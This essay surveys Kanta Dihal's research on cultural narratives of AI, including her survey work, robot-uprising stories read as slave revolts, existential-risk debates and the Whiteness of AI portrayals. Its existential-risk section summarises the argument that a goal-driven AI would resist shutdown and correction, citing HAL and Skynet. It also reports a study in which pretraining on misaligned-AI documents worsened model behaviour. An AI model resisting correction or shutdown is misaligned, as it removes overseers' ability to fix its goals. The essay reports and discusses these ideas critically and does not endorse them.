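# Kanta Dihal on cultural narratives of AI and superintelligence

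## Dihal's career and her study of hopes and fears about AI

Kanta Dihal is a scholar of science communication at Imperial College London who studies the stories people tell about science and technology, especially those about intelligent machines. She trained in literature, starting at Leiden University in 2008 with an interest in postcolonialism, as she said in Digital Earth's interview *Break the Digital Monoculture*. She went on to a master's degree in literary studies and a doctorate at Oxford, which she completed in 2018. Her doctoral research was about how people explain the conflicting interpretations of quantum physics to adults and children.

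She then spent five years at the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence at the University of Cambridge. There she led the Global AI Narratives project and wrote with the philosopher Stephen Cave, then the centre's executive director. According to her staff profile, Imperial College London's *Dr Kanta Dihal*, she moved to Imperial in March 2023. She is now an Associate Professor there and directs the master's course in science communication. She has done most of her research on AI with collaborators, usually Cave.

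Two terms recur in Dihal's research. An AI narrative is any story or portrayal, fictional or not, of a machine to which people ascribe intelligence. Dihal and her co-authors used the term this broadly in the Royal Society's *Portrayals and perceptions of AI and why they matter* (2018), applying it to Homer, the Terminator films and a newspaper article about diagnostic software. An imaginary is a picture, shared by a group or society, of what a technology is and what future it will bring. It is harder to study than a narrative because it exists in many people's minds, so researchers have to infer it, for instance from a survey. In 2019 Cave and Dihal sorted a large number of narratives into types and then, with Kate Coughlan of the BBC, surveyed people in the UK about which types they recognised and believed.

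### Four hopes and the fears attached to them

For *Hopes and fears for intelligent machines in fiction and reality* (2019), Cave and Dihal reviewed 300 works of fiction and non-fiction and sorted the attitudes they found into four hopes, each paired with a fear. They limit the claim to English-language Western stories. Each hope leads to the next. A person who has escaped death will not want to spend the extra time on drudgery, so machines take over the work. The free time then needs filling with pleasure and company, which machines can also supply, and this way of life needs defending.

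Immortality is the hope that AI will cure disease and put off death. In its most extreme form, people copy their minds into computers or move into artificial bodies. The matching fear is inhumanity, that whoever comes out of the process may no longer be the same person, or a person at all. In *The automaton chronicles*, Cave and Dihal (2018) retell a story about René Descartes that fits both the hope and the fear, though they think it is probably apocryphal. In the story, Descartes lost his five-year-old daughter Francine to scarlet fever and commissioned a clockwork copy of her that walked and talked. He took it on a voyage to Sweden. The sailors forced open its casket, the mechanical child sat up to greet them, and they threw it overboard.

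Ease is the hope that machines will do the work nobody wants. It could become obsolescence, in which people have no work and, as Dihal told Digital Earth, no purpose. In E. M. Forster's story *The Machine Stops*, humanity depends on a single vast system and worships it until it fails.

Gratification is the wish for pleasure and companionship on demand, for example from an artificial friend or lover. The corresponding fear is alienation, in which people come to prefer machines and have no more use for each other. In E. T. A. Hoffmann's *The Sandman* (1816), the protagonist, Nathanael, falls in love with a beautiful woman named Olimpia and courts her. The discovery that she is an automaton drives him to suicide.

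Dominance means power over enemies through machines that fight for their owners. It becomes uprising when the machines turn on or overpower their owners, a plot that Dihal has read as a slave revolt. The Terminator films, which began in 1984, contain both. Skynet, a defence network, becomes self-aware and makes war on the people who built it.

Cave and Dihal explain the pairing in terms of control. People want machines that can do everything a person can, but better. They reason that such a machine would need intellect and agency, and that a thing with agency can refuse. In the summary of a lecture for Cambridge's Institute of Continuing Education, Dihal wrote that the qualities that would let machines fulfil our hopes also "grant them the autonomy to choose not to fulfil them". An owner therefore benefits only while controlling a machine more capable than the owner. Cave and Dihal write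 that the underlying wish is for beings "superhuman in capacity, but subhuman in status".

This explains dominance and uprising very well. It explains the other pairs less well, because in those a machine can obey completely and the hope can still turn into a fear. Olimpia refuses nothing, and Forster's Machine breaks down without ever rebelling. A clerk loses her job to a program because the program works and her employer, who controls it, finds it cheaper. Control still decides the outcome in her case, but it is control over her own circumstances rather than over the machine. The same automation means ease for someone who chose to stop working and obsolescence for someone who did not. The framework works better if one distinguishes these two kinds of control.

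Ability also doesn't necessarily imply agency, since a program can translate a letter or steer a missile with no will of its own. But Dihal's lecture summary is about "imagined creations", and the inference is reasonable enough for these, because storytellers tend to give human freedom to machines that act like people.

Dihal's accounts also differ somewhat on how old the pairs are. She told Digital Earth that these narratives have stayed largely unchanged since the *Iliad*, in which the god Hephaestus makes golden women to help him in his forge. The history she and Cave published in 2018 describes more change. In it, the Greeks mostly associated humanoid machines with hopes, such as a servant who always obeys or a soldier who never tires. Suspicion grew in the Middle Ages, when western Europeans associated automata with the East. A fear of deception followed in the eighteenth century with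 showpieces such as a chess-playing "machine" that hid a human player. On that evidence, the habit of pairing each hope with a fear is much younger than the hopes themselves.

### The *Scary Robots* survey

A catalogue of stories leaves open whether ordinary people hold the attitudes in them. In 2019 Cave, Coughlan and Dihal, in *Scary Robots*, set out to measure this for the UK. They used an online panel that the market research firm GfK ran for the BBC. There were 1,078 respondents, and the researchers weighted the answers to match the national population. Those who had heard of AI, 85% of the total, first had the chance to describe it in their own words. They then read a short definition and eight statements, one for each hope and each fear, in random order and with no label to mark them as good or bad. All eight began with the words "AI might":

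- **Immortality:** "revolutionise medicine, treatment and drugs so that we could live forever". **Inhumanity:** "enhance our bodies so much that we become more machine than human".
- **Ease:** "make our day-to-day lives easier" by taking more chores off our hands. **Obsolescence:** leave us "over reliant on machines" and take the place of people "in jobs, relationships and socialising".
- **Gratification:** "become the perfect friend", there to listen at any time and "ready to meet our every desire". **Alienation:** satisfy our wishes "so well that we prefer AI interaction to human interaction".
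- **Dominance:** "help strengthen our military power because it could provide smarter weapons". **Uprising:** "enable computers to become more powerful than us".

Respondents marked the statements they had come across in the media or in conversation. They also rated each one on two ten-point scales, from concerned to excited and from unlikely to likely. In the table, scores of 1 to 3 count as "concerned" or "unlikely", and scores of 8 to 10 as "excited" or "likely".

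| Narrative | Recognised | Excited | Concerned | Likely | Unlikely |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Immortality | 19% | 25% | 21% | 19% | 28% |
| Inhumanity | 13% | 8% | 38% | 12% | 30% |
| Ease | 53% | 29% | 13% | 48% | 5% |
| Obsolescence | 55% | 8% | 51% | 35% | 12% |
| Gratification | 16% | 11% | 30% | 18% | 26% |
| Alienation | 20% | 8% | 51% | 18% | 25% |
| Dominance | 30% | 17% | 34% | 42% | 7% |
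| Uprising | 44% | 7% | 45% | 30% | 16% |

The descriptions of AI were better than Dihal and her co-authors had expected. Of the 622 people who described AI, 42% wrote about computers doing things that take thought, such as learning or making decisions. But 25% mentioned robots, which the researchers see as a danger because people who picture AI with a body may worry about armed robots and overlook biased algorithms. Another 7.7% expressed anxiety unprompted, 36 people in only a word or short phrase such as "scary" or "creepy".

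The authors suggest that the results give some evidence that people perceive the hopes and fears as pairs. They first argue that recognition is "broadly similar" within each pair. This is true of ease and obsolescence, at 53% and 55%. It is hard to call dominance and uprising similar, at 30% and 44%, when uprising is closer to ease, which belongs to another pair. The remaining four statements all fall between 13% and 20%, so almost any way of pairing them would produce a match. Immortality, at 19%, is closer to alienation than to its partner, inhumanity.

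Wording may explain part of the pattern. Cave and colleagues note that they phrased four of the statements as extremes (living forever, the perfect friend) and that these scored lower than the statements about gradual change. The four appear to be the two halves of immortality/inhumanity and of gratification/alienation. If so, the shared style of phrasing within each pair could alone have made its two scores similar. The obsolescence statement was meant to be about work, but it also covered relationships and socialising, which belong under alienation. The researchers acknowledge this oversight. We therefore can't know how many of the 51% who were concerned had their jobs in mind, and the evidence is weaker for the best-matched pair in the table, the only one whose recognition figures coincide.

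The paper reports only totals, but a cross-tabulation of individual answers would have been a better test of whether people see a hope and its corresponding fear as two sides of one prospect. If they do, people who recognise the hope should tend to recognise the fear as well.

The second argument, which rests on respondents' feelings, is stronger. Dihal and her co-authors wrote the gratification statement, about AI as the perfect friend, to sound wholly attractive, yet 30% of respondents were concerned and only 11% were excited. The dominance statement did little better, with 34% concerned and 17% excited. Dihal and her co-authors' explanation is that respondents looked past the cheerful phrasing to the prospect of machines replacing people, and some of the written comments support this. The average score for gratification fits less well. It was 6 out of 10, slightly on the excited side of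 the midpoint, which is possible only if people in the middle of the scale leaned towards excitement overall.

The figures do not support the paper's closing claim that in some countries most people "see downsides even in ostensibly utopian portrayals". No hopeful statement worried more than 34% of respondents. Concern passed one half only for the fears of obsolescence and alienation, at 51% each. The authors make the same mistake earlier when they write that most respondents thought four of the narratives likely to come true; the highest figure for "likely" is 48%. One could defend the claim about downsides by counting everyone who gave a middling score as having seen one, but the authors do not argue for that.

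The broader conclusion that concern exceeded excitement is numerically correct. Averaged over all eight statements, about 35% were concerned and 14% excited. But half of the statements describe something bad, so such a gap is unsurprising. For the four hopes alone, the averages are roughly 25% concerned and 21% excited. These figures show mixed feelings about AI's promises and fall some way short of a "markedly negative view".

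The uprising result needs the same caution. Nearly a third of respondents thought it likely that computers would become "more powerful than us", and only 16% thought it unlikely. But the statement doesn't mention rebellion or harm, and someone thinking of a chess program or the power of technology companies could agree with it. Men recognised the idea of an uprising more often than women (48% against 39%), which the authors tentatively attribute to science fiction's long history of being written for boys. People in better-off households also recognised it more than people in poorer ones. That surprised the authors, since British tabloids often illustrate AI news with pictures of the Terminator. If those pictures were a main source of the idea, one might expect people in poorer households to recognise it more.

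In the survey, 61.8% of respondents disagreed that they could influence how AI develops. Many older people thought they were too old to be heard, others thought the technology was unstoppable, and 29.6% wrote that nobody wanted their views ("Who is going to ask me?"). The framework's central idea is that a sense of control decides whether a prospect looks like a hope or a fear. If so, the people who felt powerless should have been more worried. Cave and colleagues report that feeling powerless was unrelated to which narratives people knew. They do not report whether it was related to concern, so they left the idea untested even though their data could have tested it.

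### Hermann's objection

Isabella Hermann, a political scientist who writes about science fiction, has challenged the use of fiction in this kind of research. In *Beware of fictional AI narratives*, Hermann (2020) discusses the film *Ex Machina*, in which a robot in the shape of a young woman overcomes the man who made her. She interprets it as a film about suppression and deception in a male-dominated world, though researchers may classify it as a story about AI. In *Artificial intelligence in fiction*, Hermann (2021) argues more generally that science fiction "tells dramas for a human audience" rather than forecasting or assessing technology. Drama needs characters, so writers make their machines human-like or autonomous, whatever real systems are like. The robot is often a metaphor for somebody, and a reader who takes it for a prediction learns little about AI and may learn something false.

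This matters for the framework because counting *The Sandman* as evidence of a fear of alienation by machines assumes that Olimpia stands for machines. She may just as well stand for a young man's habit of falling in love with his own reflection. If the same doubt applies across the 300 works, some of the fears in the catalogue are old worries about servants, women or soldiers, presented as stories about machines.

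Part of the answer to this objection is that Cave and Dihal are describing what people imagine, and their description does not have to be accurate about computers. Osawa, Miyamoto and colleagues (2022), in *Visions of Artificial Intelligence and Robots in Science Fiction*, similarly grant that technical errors may make science fiction unsuitable for serious discussion of the future, but think it could help researchers understand how people might react to new AI systems and robots. *Expert views about missing AI narratives* (2022) notes the criticism that science fiction misleads, but also quotes Cave and co-authors, who say narratives matter as the "backdrop" to the development of AI. Cave and Dihal also read the stories less naively than the objection might suggest. Their phrase about superhuman capacity and subhuman status is about servitude, and their worry that robots distract the public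 from algorithmic bias is close to Hermann's own.

Setting accuracy aside, however, makes the case for studying these stories depend on whether they affect their audiences, whatever the writer meant by the robot. A film about male power can still leave its audience afraid of computers, but whether it does is an empirical question, and the survey offers very little evidence on it. Only 14 respondents mentioned fiction when they described AI, six of them naming Steven Spielberg's film *A.I. Artificial Intelligence* and two *The Terminator*. Dihal and her coauthors call that too few to draw conclusions from. People may absorb a story and forget where they got it, but the survey asked only what they had heard "in the media or in conversation", so it cannot separate the influence of a film from that of a news report.

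### British opinion in 2026

The *Scary Robots* survey came out more than three years before ChatGPT, when the public had far less experience of AI. The Office for National Statistics has since surveyed adults in Great Britain about AI periodically, but with different questions, so its figures are not directly comparable with the earlier ones. In the latest round, ONS (2026) received answers in June from 3,510 people, out of a random sample of those who had taken part in previous official surveys. It found that 38% thought AI brings more risks than benefits, up from 25% in August 2024, while 13% thought the benefits were greater and 43% thought the two were equal. The share who expect AI to benefit them personally has hardly changed since November 2023, going from 38% to 36%. Over the same period, the share who reject that idea almost doubled, from 14% to 27%, and the undecided share shrank.

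The harms people now expect AI to cause them mostly differ from those in the stories. People most often expect fake news and information that nobody can tell from the real thing (81%), the use of personal data without consent (77%) and cybercrime (63%). All three come from how other people use AI, and none of the eight statements from 2019 covers harm of this kind. Obsolescence is the old fear that has persisted most, with almost half of adults under 50 thinking AI could put their job at risk.

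## Machine uprisings, superintelligence and the claim that stories shape policy

The *Scary Robots* survey could not show whether films make people afraid of AI. Dihal and her collaborators have nevertheless argued more broadly that stories about intelligent machines affect how people build, fund and regulate the real ones.

The claim that stories shape policy is central to *AI Narratives* (2020), which Dihal edited with Cave and the literary scholar Sarah Dillon. Its sixteen chapters examine how people in the English-speaking West, and in the older traditions behind it, have imagined intelligent machines. The book opens with Homer, whose Phaeacians own ships that steer themselves, and closes with Gabriel Recchia's computer analysis of film and television. E. R. Truitt's chapter on the Middle Ages includes a twelfth-century poem that Davidson retells in *Humanizing Machines and Dehumanizing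 Humans*. In the poem, two mechanical sentries turn away anyone without noble blood and raise the alarm if a woman who is not a virgin tries to enter.

The editors present these stories as the background against which people develop and judge AI. The book's description makes the stronger claim that the long history of such stories "shapes how the technology is developed, deployed and regulated". This claim needs much more evidence, because stories can be part of the background without changing anything. In her review, Henrickson (2020) praised the book's range but thought that its analyses largely restated a familiar view, in which intelligent machines are superhuman, slaves or both. She also wanted more on non-fiction, which matters for the claim about regulation because officials presumably read more reports than novels.

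### Robot revolts as slave revolts

Dihal's chapter *Enslaved Minds* (2020) is about the uprising narrative, the counterpart of dominance in her and Cave's framework. It begins with the dream of a life of ease. Historically, people achieved such a life by making an exploited underclass work for them. Machines have since taken over the worst of the manual labour, which raises no question of justice towards them because nobody can wrong a steam engine. Dihal thinks mental labour is different, because giving a machine mental faculties raises ethical considerations that giving it muscle power does not. Just as human slaves were right to rebel, an intelligent machine that people force to serve them might be right to rebel too.

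Davidson's summary of the chapter shows a contradiction in the owner's position. The machine counts as less than human because it is a tool, yet it is also stronger and cleverer than the people who use it. Slaveholders often defended slavery by claiming that the people they enslaved were less intelligent, but the owner of a more intelligent machine can't use that excuse.

Karel Čapek's play *R.U.R.*, first staged in 1921, fits this reading well. It introduced the word "robot", from the Czech *robota*, the forced labour that serfs owed their lords. In the play, a company sells workers made of synthetic flesh as labourers who want nothing and therefore cost very little. One of its scientists secretly makes some of them more like people. The robots then revolt and kill every human except one.

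In Ridley Scott's film *Blade Runner* (1982), a corporation makes artificial people, called replicants, to serve as soldiers, labourers and sex slaves in colonies away from Earth. A few escape and return to Earth to demand longer lives from the man who designed them. Their leader tells the policeman hunting him that being a slave means living in fear. *Blade Runner, Murderbot, and the Monstrous Machines of Corporate Capitalism* (2023) describes the revolt as against both the replicants' makers and the corporate system. This is compatible with Dihal's reading but puts more weight on the employer.

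Dihal concludes, in a passage Henrickson quotes, that the uprising narrative "is not about the technology itself" and reflects much older accounts of intelligent people being used as tools. This is convincing for these two works but less so for the uprising narrative as a whole, because Dihal chose cases (the third is Jo Walton's *Thessaly* novels) that are plainly about servitude. In *2001: A Space Odyssey*, the computer HAL starts killing the crew after learning that they may disconnect it. In the second *Terminator* film, Skynet attacks when its operators try to switch it off. One can call both of these slave revolts, since a master's power includes the power to kill, but neither machine is asking for freedom.

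Dihal's view in the chapter is also close to that of Hermann, who objected that robots in stories are often metaphors for people. If Dihal is right, a minister who takes *The Terminator* as a forecast has misunderstood what kind of story it is. Her work on policy is about the damage such misunderstandings might do.

### How stories are supposed to affect AI

The fullest version of the causal claim is in the 2018 Royal Society report, which Dihal wrote with six co-authors, including Cave and Dillon. They based the report on four workshops, held between May 2017 and May 2018, where more than 150 AI researchers, literary scholars, journalists, politicians and others discussed how people talk about AI.

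They start from the fact that most people know little about how AI works and so base their expectations on the applications they have used and the stories they have heard. Utopian stories can create hopes that the technology cannot meet, and developers may feed those hopes by promising too much. When the technology falls short, the public loses confidence in the whole field. By then, funders may have put a disproportionate amount of money into whatever the stories made prominent, at the expense of other research.

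Politicians may believe the stories themselves or respond to voters who do. The authors think this could lead a government to leave an industry alone when it needs rules, impose too many, or spend years on a danger that never arrives. False fears could also distract from existing problems, such as biased decisions by software and the loss of privacy, which are harder to turn into a gripping story.

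The authors draw their evidence from earlier technologies. In 1954 Lewis Strauss, the head of the US atomic energy agency, promised electricity "too cheap to meter", and people were still citing his promise as an example of hype decades later. Genetically modified crops became what the authors call a lightning rod. People who argued about their safety were often also arguing about corporate power and the legacy of colonialism.

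Some of the workshop participants thought that fear had been partly helpful in the nuclear industry, because it made people there build safety into their working culture. Dihal and her co-authors accept that even extreme fear can encourage early attention to safety in research and regulation. So a story is not harmful merely because it frightens people. Judging whether it is harmful also requires knowing whether the danger is real, and people who feared nuclear technology had seen Hiroshima and, later, Chernobyl.

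The historical cases are weaker evidence than the authors' confident summary suggests. They record the experiences of individual speakers and concern speeches, campaigns and news reports rather than novels or films. Most of the specific claims about AI are only that a story "can" or "may" have some effect. The authors were aware of this gap in the evidence, since they list a large survey on whether science fiction influences AI researchers as future research.

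The project's aim was also not quite neutral. In a 2018 press release, *Why portrayals and perceptions of AI matter*, the Royal Society called for more diverse portrayals to "secure public confidence in the potential of the technology", though an accurate story could just as well reduce that confidence.

### Evidence from researchers, the public, investors and governments

The evidence that stories have influence is strongest for AI researchers. Dillon and Jennifer Schaffer-Goddard interviewed researchers about their reading, and the Royal Society report cites their work, then unpublished, for the view that science fiction has a significant influence on the field. It might affect which careers people choose, what they work on and how they think about ethics. Cave said on The Good Robot podcast, in the episode *The Mythology of AI with Stephen Cave*, that many leading figures in AI openly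 say science fiction shaped them as children, and that Google has named many of its rooms after such stories.

This shows that AI researchers like science fiction, but it is weaker evidence that science fiction changed what they built. Someone who has worked on AI for twenty years will remember the robot stories she read as a child and may have forgotten stories about other subjects. A better test would compare AI researchers with people in other technical fields, or trace a design decision to a particular story.

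Dihal gave a military example in the University of Cambridge's *From Homer to HAL*, where she said that a 100-page US Navy report had referred to Isaac Asimov's laws of robotics, the rules that robots in his fiction must obey. She found this "slightly terrifying" because the laws are a storytelling device and there would be no story if they worked. Dihal does not say whether the Navy cited the laws as a model or as an example of what to avoid, so the reference shows only that the report's writers knew them.

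In Research Comms' *Interview with AI expert, Dr Kanta Dihal*, Dihal said that a survey of the British public had found that *The Terminator*, *A.I.* and *I, Robot* were the films that "influenced most people". If she meant the *Scary Robots* survey, then by her and her co-authors' own account, too few respondents mentioned fiction to support this claim.

There is little more than conjecture about whether talk of existential risk, meaning a risk of human extinction or of the permanent loss of humanity's prospects, increases investment in AI. Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues considered the question in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025). Funding for generative AI grew almost eightfold from 2022, to $25.2 billion, while such talk was also growing, but they found no evidence that one caused the other and think it simpler to suppose that ChatGPT caused both. Their point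 about causation is a good one, even though Uuk works for the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns about the dangers of advanced AI.

Governments offer a more definite case. In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a research group in San Francisco, called in a one-sentence statement for the world to treat the risk of extinction from AI as a priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Many prominent AI researchers and company heads signed it. Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026) recount that Ursula von der Leyen, president of the European Commission, repeated the warning in a speech to the European Parliament that September. They also mention SB 1047, a Californian bill that the Center helped to draft. It would have required safety tests for advanced models, but the governor vetoed it in 2024.

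However, von der Leyen was repeating a warning from experts, not the plot of a film. Her speech supports the causal claim only because Dihal and her co-authors define an AI narrative broadly enough to include that warning. On that definition, the claim that narratives influence policy means little more than that politicians listen to what people tell them about AI, which hardly anyone would deny. The speech does not show that fiction made the warning more common or easier to believe, which would be much more interesting. Cave's chapter in *AI Narratives* even suggests that fiction can do the opposite. He found that speculative non-fiction had helped to popularise the idea of uploading minds into computers, while novelists tended to explore its problems.

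Bareis and colleagues provide some indirect evidence that ideas from fiction persist in academic work. They reviewed 81 peer-reviewed papers on existential risk from AI and found that many describe AI in human terms. One predicts that machines will develop motivations as they become aware of their own mortality, which is similar to the plot of *Blade Runner*. But the researchers took the papers from only two databases and excluded books, blogs and commentaries, which they acknowledge dominate the debate, so the review is weak evidence about the best-known arguments for the risk.

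Stories may also affect AI in a way that Dihal and her co-authors did not describe in 2018, because language models now learn from text that includes stories about AI. In *Alignment Pretraining* (2026), Tice, Radmard and colleagues found that adding documents about misaligned AI, meaning AI that pursues goals its makers did not intend, made models behave worse. Adding documents about well-behaved AI cut their misalignment scores from 45% to 9%. Later training weakened these effects but did not remove them.

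### The distraction argument

The report's warning about false fears is an early version of what people now call the distraction argument, the claim that attention to existential risk draws concern and resources away from harms AI already causes. The argument became common in 2023. *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk*, by Blake Richards, Blaise Agüera y Arcas, Lajoie and Sridhar, opens by calling it a "well-known Hollywood plotline" that superintelligence (AI far more capable than people at nearly all intellectual work) threatens humanity with extinction.

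Swoboda and colleagues have set the argument out more formally. Its first premise is that talk of extinction increases hype and investment, lets technology executives dominate the policy debate, helps companies shift the discussion to the future, and leads politicians to legislate for systems that do not exist yet. The second premise is that these effects distract from present harms. Swoboda and colleagues object that many academics and others with no stake in AI companies also signed the extinction statement. They add that more investment could pay for work on both present and future harms.

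Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi tested part of the argument in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025), using three preregistered survey experiments with 10,800 participants. The participants saw news headlines that presented AI as a catastrophic risk, described its immediate harms or emphasised its benefits. The headlines about catastrophe made people more concerned about catastrophe but no less concerned about immediate harms, which still worried them much more.

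This is good evidence that worry about one kind of harm does not simply displace worry about the other. But it covers only the public's reactions to a few headlines in a survey, which may not affect people as forty years of *Terminator* films have. It is also easier for a voter to worry about two things at once than for a parliament to debate both. Governments' actions in late 2023 were mixed. President Biden's executive order on AI covered bias, fraud, privacy and lost jobs. At the British government's AI Safety Summit a few days later, three of the four round tables on risk dealt with subjects related to existential risk, and only one with democracy, civil rights and fairness.

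### Dihal on existential risk

Dihal has said little in public about existential risk or superintelligence as real prospects, or about the hype since ChatGPT, and there is no known estimate from her of how likely a catastrophe is. Her closest statements concern the myths behind the hopes for AI. For a talk at Dartmouth College, she wrote that from the Enlightenment onwards the Christian West came to see technology as a means of building a new Eden, and that Europeans then treated a lack of technology as a sign of inferiority and used it to justify colonial exploitation. She described AI as today's "key to the new Eden" and asked whether it would repeat the same subjugation. She was sceptical of the promise of paradise but took no position on whether AI could cause human extinction.

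In April 2025 Dihal gave a keynote called "A Mythology of AI" at the conference of the British Society for Literature and Science. She and Cave prefer the word "mythology", which they also use in a short book on the origins of the idea of AI. Cave explained the choice to The Good Robot, saying that a mythology is a large and often contradictory set of stories that try to explain the world and express values, but aren't straightforward forecasts. He included stories about the end of the world. People can tell mythical stories about an event that later happens, so calling stories about AI a mythology doesn't settle whether AI is dangerous.

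### Arguments that need no rebellious robot

People who take existential risk seriously can reply that a claim is not false just because it appeared in fiction first. Jules Verne wrote about men travelling to the Moon a century before NASA sent them there. The history of the uprising narrative should make someone less confident in a machine takeover if she believes in it only because she has seen so many on screen, but not if she has independent reasons.

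Swoboda and colleagues summarise those reasons, starting with the difficulty of specifying exactly what an AI should do. King Midas asked for everything he touched to turn to gold, and then found he could not eat. Whatever goal an AI has, it is more likely to achieve it if it stays switched on, acquires resources and keeps the goal unchanged. It would therefore have a reason to resist if people noticed a mistake in its goal and tried to correct it. If it had already improved itself to the point of superintelligence, they would probably fail. Unlike the slaves in Dihal's chapter, who rebel because they want lives of their own, this machine would resist because switching it off would leave its task undone.

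Recchia makes a related distinction in the last chapter of *AI Narratives*. Robots on screen malfunction or rebel, while a real system may follow its instructions too literally, for example by throwing a pancake so that it stays in the air as long as possible. He regrets that films rarely show this kind of failure. HAL and Skynet, which act when someone threatens to disconnect them, are closer to the argument about goals than the robots of *R.U.R.* are.

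Some of the argument's premises are disputed. The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell, whom Swoboda and colleagues quote, doesn't believe that a superintelligent system would fail to care about human values. Bareis and colleagues think that much of the literature treats machines too much like people, and a critic could make the same objection to the idea that a program would protect itself. These disagreements are about how AI systems will behave, so literary history cannot resolve them.

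The Royal Society report's discussion of false fears also depended on a forecast. Dihal and her co-authors wrote that human-like AI "may take decades or centuries, if it is ever possible at all". Eight years later, that timescale looks far too long to rely on. AI systems now solve long-standing open problems in mathematics and often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more, though they still make mistakes on some tasks that people find easy. This progress does not show that a takeover is likely, but critics who call existential risk a distraction can no longer assume that it is far off and now need to argue that it is improbable.

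## Race and gender in portrayals of AI and its makers

In *Enslaved Minds*, Dihal interpreted stories about robot uprisings as stories about slave revolts. But the rebels on screen rarely look like the people whom Europeans and Americans enslaved. White actors play the replicants in *Blade Runner*, for example. In *The Whiteness of AI*, Cave and Dihal (2020) treat this as part of a wider pattern in which the English-speaking West imagines intelligent machines as white. They use "white" for the colour and "White" for the ethnicity, and their claim covers machines that are either or both.

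### Four kinds of white machine

Cave and Dihal first cite other researchers' experiments to establish that people see race in machines. Bartneck and colleagues recoloured pictures of Nao, a small humanoid robot, to match the skin of White and Black people in stock photographs, then asked participants what race the robot was. Between 53% and 70% named the race that matched the colour, and only 7% to 20% chose "does not apply". Strait and colleagues studied online comments on videos of three female androids. The Black and East Asian androids drew more than twice as many dehumanising comments as the White one. In a video game in which players were supposed to shoot only armed targets, they showed similar biases against Black robots and Black people.

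Cave and Dihal then survey four kinds of portrayal. Their main example of a humanoid robot is Sophia, a talking machine with a White woman's face, which Saudi Arabia made a citizen in 2017. Chatbots and virtual assistants have no skin, but their speech can suggest a race. The scholar Mark Marino describes the speech of ELIZA, a chatbot from 1966, as standard White middle-class English. For stock images, Cave and Dihal ran two Google searches in April 2020, using a browser that kept their location and search history from affecting the results. Most of the humanlike figures were white. In film and television, White actors play the Terminator, RoboCop and Ava in *Ex Machina*, and a White actor voices HAL, which has no body.

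The pattern is familiar from presentations on AI, but Cave and Dihal give examples of it without measuring how common it is. Their search for "artificial intelligence" produced only four pictures to which they could assign a race, two of human hands and two of white robots. The search for "artificial intelligence robot" gave a clearer majority. They chose the films as examples, and did not count AI characters overall or compare them with other leading roles, most of which Hollywood also gave to White actors.

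Two of their sources support their argument less well than it seems. Riek and Howard, whom they quote on the Whiteness of robots, wrote that the vast majority of androids look "Asian or Caucasian". And an anecdote about Apple neglecting African American English comes from the team working on Siri's speech recognition, so it concerns the speech Siri could understand, not the voice it answered in.

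### Why a superior machine would be White

Cave and Dihal offer three explanations. The simplest is that most people who make films and robots in the West are White and think of White people as the default, so a designer who wants a machine to look human makes it look White without noticing. Cave and Dihal accept this explanation but think it is insufficient, because the same industries have often given other races to their aliens. Ming the Merciless, the tyrant in *Flash Gordon*, is an East Asian stereotype, and critics have called Jar Jar Binks in *Star Wars* a caricature of a West Indian. So, they argue, something about AI in particular must lead White creators to make it White. The contrast would be stronger evidence if they had also counted the White aliens, such as Superman.

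Their main explanation uses the sociologist Joe Feagin's idea of the "white racial frame", the stock of stereotypes, images and stories through which Western societies rank White people above others. Colonisers justified their rule by claiming to be more intelligent than the people they ruled, and universities long kept people of colour out of the professions. Audiences who have learned to associate intelligence and professional work with White people will tend to imagine a machine as White if it can reason about anything or do a lawyer's job.

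The same reasoning applies to machines that people fear. An AI that outwits and conquers humanity has to be superior to its makers, and Cave and Dihal argue that White audiences cannot imagine being surpassed by a race they regard as inferior, so they imagine a superlative version of themselves, such as Arnold Schwarzenegger's Terminator. The film scholar Richard Dyer saw Schwarzenegger's physique as a display of mental superiority, since a bodybuilder achieves it by thought and planning. The need for a worthy opponent would also explain why the rebels in *Blade Runner* are White even though their story is about slavery.

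Ming is a difficult case for this argument because he is a non-White conqueror from the tradition of "Yellow Peril" stories, in which White people feared such conquerors. Cave and Dihal could reply that those stories gave the invaders cruelty or numbers rather than superior intelligence, but they would need evidence for that.

The remaining explanation, which Cave and Dihal present as a hypothesis, builds on the hope for a life of ease. Wealthy White households have long depended on the work of women of colour while preferring not to notice them. A white robot servant could let such a household keep its leisure without having people of colour in the house. Cave and Dihal cite Jennifer Rhee's observation that advertisements for household robots show White middle-class families at leisure and leave out the women who now do the cleaning.

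Together, the arguments from superiority and from ease account for White machines that rule the world as well as those that do housework. The arguments are hard to test because almost any White machine would fit one or the other. Cave and Dihal acknowledge the limits of their method, quoting the scholar Carolyn de la Peña, who wrote that research on Whiteness has to be satisfied with "identifying possible motivations".

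The harms they predict are also conjectures. White machines could strengthen the association between Whiteness and intelligence, which could influence who wants to work in AI and whom employers hire. Debate about automation could focus on the jobs of White professionals, although marginalised groups are likely to suffer more. People already tend to favour a computer's suggestion over a person's, and they might do so even more when they think of the computer as White and the person is not. Dihal repeated the last warning when the University of Cambridge announced the paper, saying that such systems "could have dangerous consequences".

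The warning about automated decisions is the most serious of these and has the least support. Software that scores a loan application usually has no face or voice, so it is unclear why anyone would think of it as White. Quillette's *The White of the AI* (2021), a hostile opinion piece, objected that the essence of AI is "the automation of mathematics and logic". The objection misses the point of most of the paper, which is about robots' bodies, voices and pictures, but it has some merit when applied to automated decisions.

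### Park's response and the diversity dilemma

In *More than Skin Deep* (2021), a reply to Cave and Dihal in the same journal, the philosopher Shelley Park agrees that the Whiteness of AI matters but thinks they neglected gender. Designers who copied themselves would make robots that resembled male engineers, whereas many robots resemble those engineers' idealised wives, daughters and secretaries. Sophia's creator says he modelled its features partly on Audrey Hepburn and partly on his wife. Park also re-examined Cave and Dihal's image search and found that 14 of the 18 robots illustrated looked male. They all seemed deep in solitary thought, several in the pose of Rodin's *Thinker*, whereas companies sell AI as an attentive female helper.

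Park adds that White machines do not always stand for intelligence. Odi, for example, an ageing android in the television series *Humans*, is breaking down and losing his memory. She also does not think that more diverse casting would solve the problem. Cave and Dihal had pointed out that a White actor voices Bender, the Mexican-made robot in *Futurama*. But Bender is a drinker and gambler who embodies stereotypes about Mexican men, and casting a Mexican actor would not change that.

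In *Race and AI*, Cave and Dihal (2021) replied to Park, agreeing with her main points but arguing that only White machines have this variety. They write that Western culture treats White people as individuals who can be anything, whether heroes or thugs, while a person of colour on screen represents a whole group and gets only the roles that stereotypes allow.

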